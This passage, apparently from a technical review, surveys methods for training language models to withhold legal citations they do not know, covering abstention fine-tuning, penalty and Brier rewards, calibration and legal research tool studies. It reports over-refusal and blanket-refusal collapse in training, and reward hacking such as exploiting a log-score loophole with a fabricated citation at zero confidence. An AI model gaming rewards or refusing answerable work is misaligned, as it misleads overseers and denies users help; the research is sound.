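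The same paper gives another cause, which is that a model can learn to answer a question during fine-tuning while the target still says "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest this could be common. LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of the questions right before any fine-tuning and 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gain may be better guessing, but the model was probably capable of answering many of the questions marked unknown. A legal developer could first train the model briefly on the format of citation requests and then sort the cases.

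*GRAIT* (2025) tries to reduce false abstention by weighting the refusal examples. It estimates how training on each example would change the model, and gives more weight to those that push the model towards refusing unknown questions without also pushing it towards refusing known ones. This might reduce the conflict within contrast pairs, but weighting can't add a signal that the model lacks.

### Controlling refusals after training

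The early methods fix the model's level of caution during training. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) makes it adjustable afterward. Each training answer begins with a marker that labels it as a refusal or a reply. In use, the model assigns the refusal marker a probability, and the developer chooses how high it must be before the model refuses. A law firm could set a lower threshold for citation requests than for general questions. The method also allows separate markers for different kinds of refusal, so a legal version could have one for missing identifiers. The marker doesn't guarantee that the text after it is a refusal.

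Another problem is that a model may withhold only when a prompt tells it to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which half the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the *system prompt*, the text a developer places before every conversation.

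That is sensible advice, but the failure isn't inevitable. Cheng and colleagues trained their supervised model on questions without such an instruction, and it still learned to refuse. A lawyer who asks for the *Malcolm* citation is unlikely to add "if you know it", so the training set should include many plain requests for which the target response withholds the number.

The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared two orders for teaching models to refuse harmful requests and questions whose answers they don't know. Models that learned to refuse the unknown questions first kept their general ability and factual accuracy, while models trained in the reverse order lost a substantial part of both. This suggests teaching a legal model to withhold citations before its safety training, although the experiment did not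 involve citations.

A model with a search tool needs different labels from a closed-book model. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) sorts questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved documents contain it. The model learns to refuse only when neither source has the answer. If a search finds the *Malcolm* opinion with its citation, the model should give the citation, even though it couldn't do so closed-book. Reusing closed-book labels would teach the model to ignore a good search result.

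All of this work uses general questions and mostly trains models to give plain refusals. It gives a legal developer better control over how often a model declines, but it doesn't test whether a model can withhold one detail while still sharing the rest of what it knows.

### Preference pairs made from corrupted citations

Sorting citations for each model takes a lot of work. Ovcharov tried an approach that needs no annotators, in which he corrupted correct citations and trained the model to prefer the originals. He built 2,244 pairs from Ukrainian court decisions of 2024. Both texts in a pair came from the same template and differed only in the citation.

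He describes four kinds of corruption, but two of them work the same way in practice:

| Corruption | Example or method |
|---|---|
| Another article of the same code | Article 625 of the Civil Code becomes Article 130 |
| Another code (two of the four kinds) | Article 625 of the Civil Code becomes Article 625 of the Criminal Code |
| An article that doesn't exist | The new number is between 9000 and 9999 |

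Ovcharov trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the preference method that Cheng and colleagues' table reports. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred − gain of rejected))

The *gain* of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. On 224 pairs held back from training, the model ranked the original above the corrupted version 99.7% of the time, averaged over three runs.

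Ovcharov warns against concluding much from this. No Ukrainian code has articles numbered in the 9000s, so the model can reject about a quarter of the corrupted texts just by the length of the article number. In another half, the name of the code doesn't fit the surrounding text. The model passed 95% accuracy within the first quarter of its first pass through the data, which suggests the task was easy.

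In the remaining quarter of pairs, the article comes from the right code. The model must have ranked nearly all of these correctly too, since it made at most one mistake in each run. But the original articles came from real decisions, while the replacements were random. Courts cite some articles far more often than others, so a model could probably rank most of these pairs correctly by preferring the more common article, without knowing which one governs the dispute.

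Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model withholds citations when it should. Both texts in every pair contain a citation, so the training includes no example of withholding and the test gives no credit for it. The test also supplies the right answer as one of two options. A model whose only source for *Malcolm* is the treatise could easily choose 995 F.2d 346 over 9954 F.2d 346, because the Federal Reporter's second series has no volume 9954. It would still have to guess if asked for the citation without any options.

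The DPO formula makes this gap possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the two gains. The model can reduce the loss by making 9954 F.2d 346 less likely, and its most likely answer could still be a third citation, such as 991 F.2d 512, instead of the right one.

The method could even make fabrication worse, because it always trains the model to prefer the real citation, whether or not the model knows it. Pairs with unknown citations can introduce new facts, just as ordinary fine-tuning on unknown answers can. Gekhman and colleagues studied only supervised training, but they suggest that their findings may also apply to DPO.

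Corrupted citations could still be useful alongside pairs that fit the model:

| Does the model know the *Malcolm* citation? | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 995 F.2d 346 | A refusal to give the number |
| Yes | 995 F.2d 346 | 995 F.2d 364 |
| No | No number, with what the commentary says | 991 F.2d 512, the model's own guess |
| No | No number, with what the commentary says | A bare refusal |

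The second row is the only one that uses a corrupted citation, and the error is too small to detect from the format. Ovcharov recommends corruptions that are similarly hard to detect for statutes, such as a neighbouring article in the same chapter or a provision that was no longer in force at the date of the decision. He also recommends testing the trained model on open questions, where it has to write the citation itself. For withholding, that test should include cases whose numbers the model doesn't know.

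## Rewards that make withholding worthwhile

Fine-tuning needs a target answer for every question. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance which citations the model should withhold, but the scores have to make withholding worthwhile.

The usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model never gains by withholding a citation. Even a guess with a one-in-30,000 chance of being right has a higher expected score than withholding.

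### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is how confident the model should be before it answers. If the model has a chance p of being right, its average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. Below that, the model does better by abstaining, which scores 0. The table gives the average scores for a model that is 30% sure of a page number and 95% sure of a famous citation, assuming it is right that often.

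| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Page number, 30% sure | Famous citation, 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | 0.5 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the middle row, but their formula gives 3.)

At all three thresholds, the model should withhold the page number and give the famous citation. The choice of t matters for half-remembered citations. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer when t is 0.5 and withhold when t is 0.75. Where a law firm sets the threshold depends on how much a wrong citation would harm it.

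Almost any penalty for a wrong answer is enough to discourage a blind guess. If the guess has a one-in-30,000 chance of being right, deducting 0.0001 points makes it a loss on average. A mild penalty is therefore enough for the *Malcolm* request, provided the model can tell when it is guessing.

Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests, with t stated in each question, much as some exams include a warning that wrong answers lose marks. Other researchers have since used it to train models.

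### Training with a fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. They trained open models on a set of factual questions called CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the closed-book averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
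|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuned on "I don't know" targets | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| −1 for wrong answers and abstentions alike | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The TruthRL and fine-tuned versions abstained about equally often, but the TruthRL version gave far more right answers, so it was better at choosing which questions to decline. With TruthRL, Llama gave only about one fewer right answer per 100 questions than with the instruction alone, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave about four fewer.

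The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so an abstention beats the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining if it invents six citations for *Malcolm* and abstains twice, but towards answering if it recalls a citation correctly six times out of eight.

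The developer therefore doesn't have to sort the questions beforehand. When Wei and colleagues added labels that sorted them, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 on CRAG. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. This test and the next two supplied retrieved documents with each question.

They also tried different rewards for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 amounts to a threshold of 0.25, and a reward of 0.5 to a threshold of 0.75. As the reward went from lowest to neutral to highest, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%.

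Wei and colleagues concluded that a neutral reward for withholding works best, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead, the model trained with the highest reward for withholding would score best, at 3.1 points per 100 questions compared with −1.6 for the neutral one.

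Preference training on a fixed set of answer pairs produced 51.1% wrong answers on average, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. Regenerating the pairs from the updated model reduced this to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%. A developer who uses the citation pairs described earlier should therefore expect to regenerate them and to watch for the point where more training increases wrong answers.

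### The hallucination tax

Ordinary reinforcement learning can remove caution that a model already had, as the third row of the table shows. Before training that scored abstentions as errors, Llama abstained on 14.8% of questions; afterward, it abstained on none. Demir likewise cites *AbstentionBench*, a comparison across twenty datasets, as evidence that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

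*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) examines this side effect with maths problems that have no answer. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of the problems in one unanswerable set. When the training also included unanswerable problems and gave a point for refusing them, it refused 81%, and its accuracy on a standard set of answerable problems stayed at 70%. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 0% to 79%, and its accuracy fell from 43% to 40%. But a small Qwen model specialised in maths barely changed, refusing only 4%.

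A request for the citation of *Varghese*, the case that ChatGPT invented in *Mata*, is the legal equivalent of an unanswerable problem. No model should answer it, so a developer can reward refusal without testing what the model knows. *Malcolm* does have a citation, and whether a model should withhold it depends on what that model knows. Training only on invented cases could therefore teach a model to reject suspicious names but still guess the citations of real cases.

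### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A fixed penalty gives a model one level of caution. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the level adjustable by stating a random threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match. But their small Qwen model refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

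*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the fault may lie in how GRPO processes the scores. After subtracting the group's average, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In the group with six invented citations and two abstentions, each invention scores −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, each abstention gets 1.73 and each invention gets −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty no longer has any effect. This happens often, because most groups in training contain only one or two different scores.

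The fix is to stop dividing, but this leaves the penalties for high thresholds so large that they can outweigh everything else. The researchers therefore gradually scaled down the scores at high thresholds during training. The scaling applies equally to rewards and penalties, so it doesn't change when answering is better than withholding.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on 30,000 maths and factual questions. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model abstained more often, from about 19% of the time to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. At a threshold of 0.9, that accuracy should have been at least 90%.

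The results were much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions that is the closest of the eight tests to recalling a citation. When the model had to answer, it got fewer than 5% right. Its accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The model did guess less. Its score, which deducts points for wrong answers, improved from −0.213 to −0.107, but refusing every question would have scored 0. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves the model with less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. The same is probably true of citations to obscure judgments.

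*I-CALM* (2026) describes an approach that requires no further training. The prompt includes the payoffs, a request for the model's confidence, and instructions to be humble and truthful. A law firm could do this with a closed model. But the effect may depend heavily on the model, as it did when Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess at citations.

### Paying for honest confidence

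A model can also learn to state a confidence with each answer, which makes it possible to choose the threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward:

reward = right − (q − right)²

Here *right* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecast error.

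Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right about a page number. If it states 30%, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, or 0.09 on average. If it claims 95% instead, the average falls to −0.33. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means the model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right.

When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p². This is never negative, so guessing still never loses on average. The reward encourages the model to hedge, so the developer needs a separate rule that removes any citation below the chosen threshold.

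Wu and colleagues derived the same formula from the penalty rule by rescaling the rule so that all scores lie between −1 and 1, then averaging it over every threshold from 0 to 1. Training with the Brier reward therefore amounts to preparing the model for all thresholds at once.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that came with passages, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. Their method gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and almost the same accuracy (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other datasets, the error was 0.21 with their method, 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.40 before either kind of training. The main test supplied passages, so it mostly shows that the model can tell when a passage lacks evidence. Noticing that a fact is missing from its own memory may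 be harder.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model on maths with this type of reward. On hard maths problems, letting it abstain raised the logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer answers. A model that is nearly always wrong can be well calibrated by always stating low confidence, so this result doesn't show that the small model could pick out the few answers it knew.

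The same researchers trained models to flag individual doubtful claims within an answer. They highlighted the claims instead of deleting them because removing a step from a maths solution makes the rest hard to follow. A citation is easier to remove, since a sentence about *Malcolm* still makes sense without the number.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic rule instead, which gives log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is also a proper scoring rule, but a model can get the maximum score of 0 by deliberately citing the nonexistent volume 9954 of the Federal Reporter and stating zero confidence. Adding a point for each right answer doesn't fix this, because an honest 30% guess would still average −0.31. The Brier reward avoids the problem because an honest guess never averages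 below zero.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence that follows. They trained Llama 3 8B on closed-book trivia, which is closer to citation recall than answering questions about a supplied passage is. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, with accuracy unchanged at 63%. A probe on the model's internal activity was about as well calibrated but had a lower AUROC of 0.82.

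Developers should still watch for loopholes in the reward, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

### What goes wrong with citations

A grader that rejects correct citations makes the model too cautious. Suppose the grader's database lacks 30% of the real citations to obscure cases, and the grader counts those as fabrications. A model that always cites these cases correctly would be marked correct only 70% of the time. At t = 0.75, it would score higher by refusing all requests about obscure cases.

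Wei and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one. The model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and it abstained on the rest. A legal developer should ask only about cases whose citations are on file, and the file should include parallel citations such as the two for *Noland*.

The penalty itself can also cause blanket refusal. If a model knows 10% of the citations in its training questions and answers everything at t = 0.9, it averages −8 points per question. Refusing everything immediately raises the average to 0. Every response in a group then gets the same score, so GRPO gives the model no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this type of collapse. To reduce the risk, a developer could include plenty of citations that the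 model knows and sometimes set the threshold to 0, as He and colleagues did in about a tenth of their training prompts.

If the model chooses its own cases, it can also avoid penalties by citing only famous ones. Training requests should therefore name the case, and some should name obscure cases whose citations the model can recall.

The most serious gap concerns second-hand knowledge. A reward for correct identifiers gives full marks to a model that learned *Noland*'s number from a law-firm note and then describes the judgment as if it had read the opinion. For *Malcolm*, it gives the same score of 0 to a bare refusal, an accurate summary of the treatise, and an invented holding, as long as the answer leaves out the number.

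### An illustrative reward in parts

Scoring each part of the answer separately would address some of this. The numbers below are illustrative. The penalty rule, with t = 0.9, applies to the identifier.

| Part of the answer | Right | Wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case name | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Court | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Year | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Identifier | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Basis: the opinion, commentary or nothing | 1 | −1 | 0 |

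Repeating something from the user's question earns no points. If the user gives the name of the case and asks for its citation, some possible answers score as follows:

| Case | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Malcolm* | Court, year and "from commentary", no number | 1.4 |
| *Malcolm* | Bare refusal | 0 |
| *Malcolm* | Court, year, "from commentary" and an invented number | −7.6 |
| *Noland* | Court, year, right number and "from commentary" | 2.4 |
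| *Noland* | Court, year, right number and "from the opinion" | 0.4 |

The model now earns more for telling the *Malcolm* user what it knows than for refusing outright, and it loses points for claiming first-hand knowledge of *Noland*. It earns a point for saying it doesn't recognise *Dolberry*, a case missing from its training text.

The basis score is the hardest to implement. Grading it requires knowing what the model's training text contained, which means using an open corpus or invented judgments. The training questions also need a balanced mix of the four states of knowledge. If most of them concerned cases known from commentary, the model could usually earn the point by answering "from commentary" every time. It might also learn the label from clues such as how famous the case is, which could fail on new cases.

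The reward also doesn't depend on what the model says about the holding, so the model could still invent one without penalty. Catching this would require a separate grader that compares the model's description with the commentary.

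## What to say when only commentary is available

A model that withholds the *Malcolm* citation still has to give the user some answer. Suppose the treatise paragraph gave it the court, the year and the subject. The model could reply in at least five ways:

| Type of answer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I don't know the citation." | Leaves out everything the model does know |
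| Hedged number | "It may be 991 F.2d 512, but please check." | The number is invented |
| Partial citation | "*Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* (2d Cir. 1993). I don't have the volume or page." | Too incomplete for a brief |
| Description attributed to commentary | "Commentators discuss it as a case on the limits of joint asbestos trials." | Second-hand |
| Pointer | "Search for the name in CourtListener, among Second Circuit opinions from 1992 to 1994." | Leaves the search to the user |

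The last three fit into one short answer. The pointer should give a range of years, because a search limited to the wrong year would miss the opinion.

Attributing the description to commentary is hard because a closed-book model can't reliably tell whether it learned something from an opinion or from a treatise. The model could instead write that the description comes from memory and that it has not checked the opinion. That statement is true wherever the knowledge came from, but it is less informative because it would fit every case.

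The model also shouldn't name a particular treatise, because it might replace an invented case citation with an invented treatise citation. Huang and colleagues' models often named the wrong source.

### A warning doesn't stay with the number

A hedged citation number can be copied without its warning. If a legal assistant copies 991 F.2d 512 into a draft and leaves the warning in the chat window, the partner who reviews the draft sees an ordinary citation. The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin* copied his fake cases from another brief, so he would probably never have seen a warning given to whoever first found them.

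There is a reasonable case for hedging. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, point out that an abstention doesn't tell the user which answers are plausible or how likely they are. Their example is a doctor choosing a treatment. A report that gives one condition a 60% probability and mentions two others is more useful than no answer.

A lawyer looking for a citation can find it by looking up the case by name, and a guess at one of 30,000 possible numbers doesn't make that search any easier. A hedged guess makes more sense if the model has a 70% chance of being right, but even then the developer could have it write "volume 995, probably near page 346", which nobody can paste into a brief as a citation.

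Hedging is more useful for the other parts of the answer, such as the year. Band and colleagues judge a text's calibration by the probabilities a reader infers from it.

The researchers first have the model write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merges these into one paragraph that states each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared, and the researchers fine-tune the first model on the merged paragraphs. They then train it with reinforcement learning, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gives to the right answer.

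Suppose a model writes 20 paragraphs about *Malcolm*. All 20 name the Second Circuit, 18 give 1993, and each has a different reporter citation. A paragraph merging them would state the court firmly, give the year with about 90% confidence, and leave out the reporter citation.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way on trivia. The model became much better calibrated than a copy trained only for accuracy, with comparable or better accuracy. This held for science and biomedical questions and for writing short biographies, a task it had not been trained on.

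A model that is well calibrated on average can still give some odd individual answers. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", but Byrne comes from South Africa. The evaluation also told readers to rely on the text, so it measured whether they understood the warnings, not whether the warnings are kept when someone copies part of the answer into another document.

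### A less specific answer can still be right

When ChatGPT was asked several times for Mark Bils's date of birth, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses this example to argue that models often give a wrong specific answer when they could have given a correct, less specific one.

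They built a set of 12,452 questions, each with several right answers ranked from most to least specific. For example, the answers to where the actress Fiona Lewis was born are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and its informativeness falls with each step down:

informativeness = e^(−λ × (level − 1))

Here λ sets how quickly less specific answers lose value. If λ is 0.5, the three birthplaces are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A wrong answer and "I don't know" are both worth 0.

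Yona and colleagues also tested a way to produce such answers, called DRAG. The model answers a question several times, and a second prompt asks what the answers have in common. If they share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know". These are the approximate results for the medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2:

| Method | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right but less specific |
|---|---|---|---|
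| Ordinary answering | 50% | – | 5% |
| Prompts that allow "I don't know" | 35–37% | 20% | 5% |
| DRAG | 35–37% | 7% | 20% |

Both methods reduced errors by about the same amount, but DRAG gave true answers in many cases where the other method refused. It also did well on obscure subjects. Accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply as subjects became less well known, while accuracy at any level of specificity stayed fairly flat. Similarly, a model that has read one paragraph about *Malcolm* can probably give a correct general answer more reliably than a specific one.

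The method needs some adapting for citations. The ten guesses at the *Malcolm* citation in the earlier example have only "F.2d, somewhere in volumes 987 to 996" in common, which is true but hardly useful for finding a judgment. The model should instead give the court and the approximate year, which people can search for.

Yona and colleagues also warn that less specific answers are easier to guess. A model can guess that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia. It can also guess that a suit against National Gypsum is American and involves building materials, even if it has never read about the case. Such guesses about *Dolberry*, the case missing from the model's training text, would look like knowledge, so the model should leave them out or label them as inferences from the name.

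### How lawyers cite a source they know through another

Lawyers already have ways to show that they know one source through another. The *Bluebook*, the main US citation manual, lets a writer cite the original and then add "cited in" or "quoted in" and the second source. Users of OSCOLA, the Oxford guide that is standard in UK law schools, join the two sources with the same phrases. For *Noland*, whose number the model learned from commentary, the result would look like this:

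*Noland v. Land of the Free*, 114 Cal.App.5th 426 (2025), *cited in* [the law-firm note]

A writer uses "quoted in" for a passage whose words they took from a secondary source. A lawyer who uses the phrase still has a duty to read the case before relying on it in court.

Both forms begin with the full citation of the original, so they don't work for *Malcolm*, where the number is exactly what the model lacks. A model that has learned the "cited in" format might even invent a number to complete it. The safer approach is to reverse the order and cite the text that is available:

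[The treatise, with its section number] (discussing *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* (2d Cir. 1993))

A court would still expect the full citation of *Malcolm*, but everything in this version is true. It suits a system with access to the treatise, because a closed-book model would have to recall the treatise's title and section number.

### Permission to leave the number out

Models often cite legal sources without being asked. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested whether one extra sentence could stop this. Four models received 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exams, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but didn't mention citations. Each question had one governing article, which Liao confirmed against two answer manuals and the official database of laws.

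With the ordinary prompt, 33% to 63% of the models' civil-law responses gave the right answer without citing the governing article, and some of these cited nothing. In criminal law, 15% to 22% of responses cited the governing article but chose the wrong answer.

On one civil-law question, Gemma answered correctly in all five attempts but never cited article 1146, which governs the question. It cited other articles 15 times instead, and most pairs of attempts had no article in common. Liao counts even other relevant articles as misses, but citations that change this much between attempts are probably guesses.

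Liao then added a sentence to the civil-law prompts that let a model reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the exact number:

| Model | Responses citing an article, before and after | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.7%, then 5.3% | 71.3%, then 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5%, then 5.1% | 42.5% both times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7%, then 4.9% | 37.1%, then 38.0% |
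| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4%, then 57.3% | 74.7%, then 72.4% |

Three of the models almost stopped citing articles, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points. Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and it still cited an article in more than half of its responses. When Liao asked directly for up to three governing articles, Qwen included the right one for 42.4% of civil-law questions, compared with 5.1% to 6.8% for the other models. Perhaps Qwen kept citing the articles it could recall correctly, but this is uncertain because Liao counted only whether an article number appeared, not whether it was right.

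Because of the same limitation, GPT-4o-mini probably withheld some correct article numbers along with the wrong ones. It had cited the governing article in about 8% of its ordinary responses, but after the change it cited any article in only 4.9%.

In the three models that almost stopped citing articles, 85.7% of the responses without an article number still referred to the law with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". Such a phrase is the statutory version of a partial citation. It is accurate if the Civil Code is the right law, but it leaves the reader to search more than a thousand articles.

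Liao also gave the models the numbers of civil-law articles and asked them to recite the full text. GPT-4o-mini admitted uncertainty about every one, although it had cited articles in 89.7% of its ordinary answers. These results are compatible, though Liao calls them an "Admission Paradox". A person can know which article covers a subject without being able to recite it. The recitation prompt also included an instruction not to guess, which the ordinary prompt lacked.

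The extra sentence may have less effect for the *Malcolm* user, who asks for the citation directly. When LegalCiteBench's questions asked for citations, a similar instruction had almost no effect on Mistral-7B. Multiple-choice questions are also easier, because a model can often eliminate wrong options without identifying the governing rule. The sentence is better suited to a request for a memo on joint trials, where the model could discuss *Malcolm* by name and leave out the number.

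### When a search finds only commentary

A model with a search tool doesn't have to rely on memory, but the search might return the treatise and some law-firm notes without the opinion. The model then needs to detect that the opinion is missing.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A checker can apply this test without knowing the right answer. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items.

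For *Malcolm*, the result depends on the question:

| Retrieved text | "What is the citation?" | "What did the court hold?" |
|---|---|---|
| Treatise paragraph without the number | Insufficient | Sufficient, but second-hand |
| Law-firm note with 995 F.2d 346 | Sufficient | Sufficient, but second-hand |
| Opinion without its reporter citation | Insufficient | Sufficient and first-hand |

The table assumes that the treatise and the note both describe the holding. The words "second-hand" and "first-hand" are an addition, because the test does not cover who wrote the text. A system that answers legal questions would need a separate check for that. It could start with the database a document came from, then look for features of an opinion, such as a docket number and the judges' names. It would have to check each claim, since one answer may take its number from a note and its quotation from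 the opinion.

Sufficient text can also be wrong. A note with the misprint 995 F.2d 364 would count as sufficient because it contains a plausible answer. If another note gave the correct number, the text would be contradictory and therefore insufficient. The system could then look up both numbers in a case database to see which one belongs to *Malcolm*.

Without such a check, search can make models less cautious. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop was appropriate, because the retrieved text often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text didn't contain it.

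Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict. The models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, usually because they already knew the answer or guessed well. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. If a search for a citation finds only the treatise paragraph but the model remembers a number, the system can do better by looking up that number and giving it only if the case name matches.

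### A research tool with no judgments to search

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three research tools between March and May 2024. Two could search cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, came close to having only commentary available, since it could search only articles and guides that Thomson Reuters's in-house lawyers had written or edited.

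| Tool | Accurate answers | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% |

The remaining answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They made up about a third of the total for Westlaw and just over a sixth for each of the other two.

Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers to its smaller collection. This is plausible, since 30 of the questions were about facts such as who wrote a particular opinion, which a practice guide is unlikely to mention. But they didn't test this explanation separately, and the three tools also differed in their search methods and perhaps in how readily they refused. A proper test would run the same system twice on the same questions, once with the opinions in its collection and once without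 them.

Some of the incomplete answers clearly had other causes. On a question about a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. A better search might have found a relevant article in the same collection.

The 62% isn't an abstention rate either, because "incomplete" covers irrelevant answers and correct answers without a citation as well as refusals. Ask Practical Law AI also refused most questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels, and these refusals count as incomplete. The ideal answer would correct the mistake, but a refusal is much better than an invented case. There were 22 such questions, so they account for at most 11 of the 62 percentage points.

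The small collection also doesn't explain some of the tool's false answers. In one answer, the tool said that the US government can be sued over certain wrongs by federal officers only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests at the time. The article it cited correctly said the opposite and named the Supreme Court case that settled the point. An answer attributed to commentary therefore still has to match what the commentary says.

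These figures describe the 2024 versions of the products. Magesh and colleagues noticed some of the tools' answers changing even during the study.

### Mistaking a description for the source

Several of the errors in *Hallucination-Free?* arose when a tool presented one text's description of another as the original. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court can't excuse a late filing. The rules contain no such paragraph. The tool had retrieved a 1996 bankruptcy court opinion, and it seems to have presented the judge's comment about the rules as the text of the rules.

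Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about abortion law. It described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that discusses *Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, but the link worked and *Reynolds* had not been overturned, so checking the status of the linked case would not have revealed the problem.

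Suppose a law firm writes in a note that *Malcolm* "makes large joint trials risky" and gives the citation. A language model could then write that the Second Circuit held large joint trials to be risky, and cite 995 F.2d 346. The citation would be correct, but the sentence would present the law firm's advice as the court's holding.

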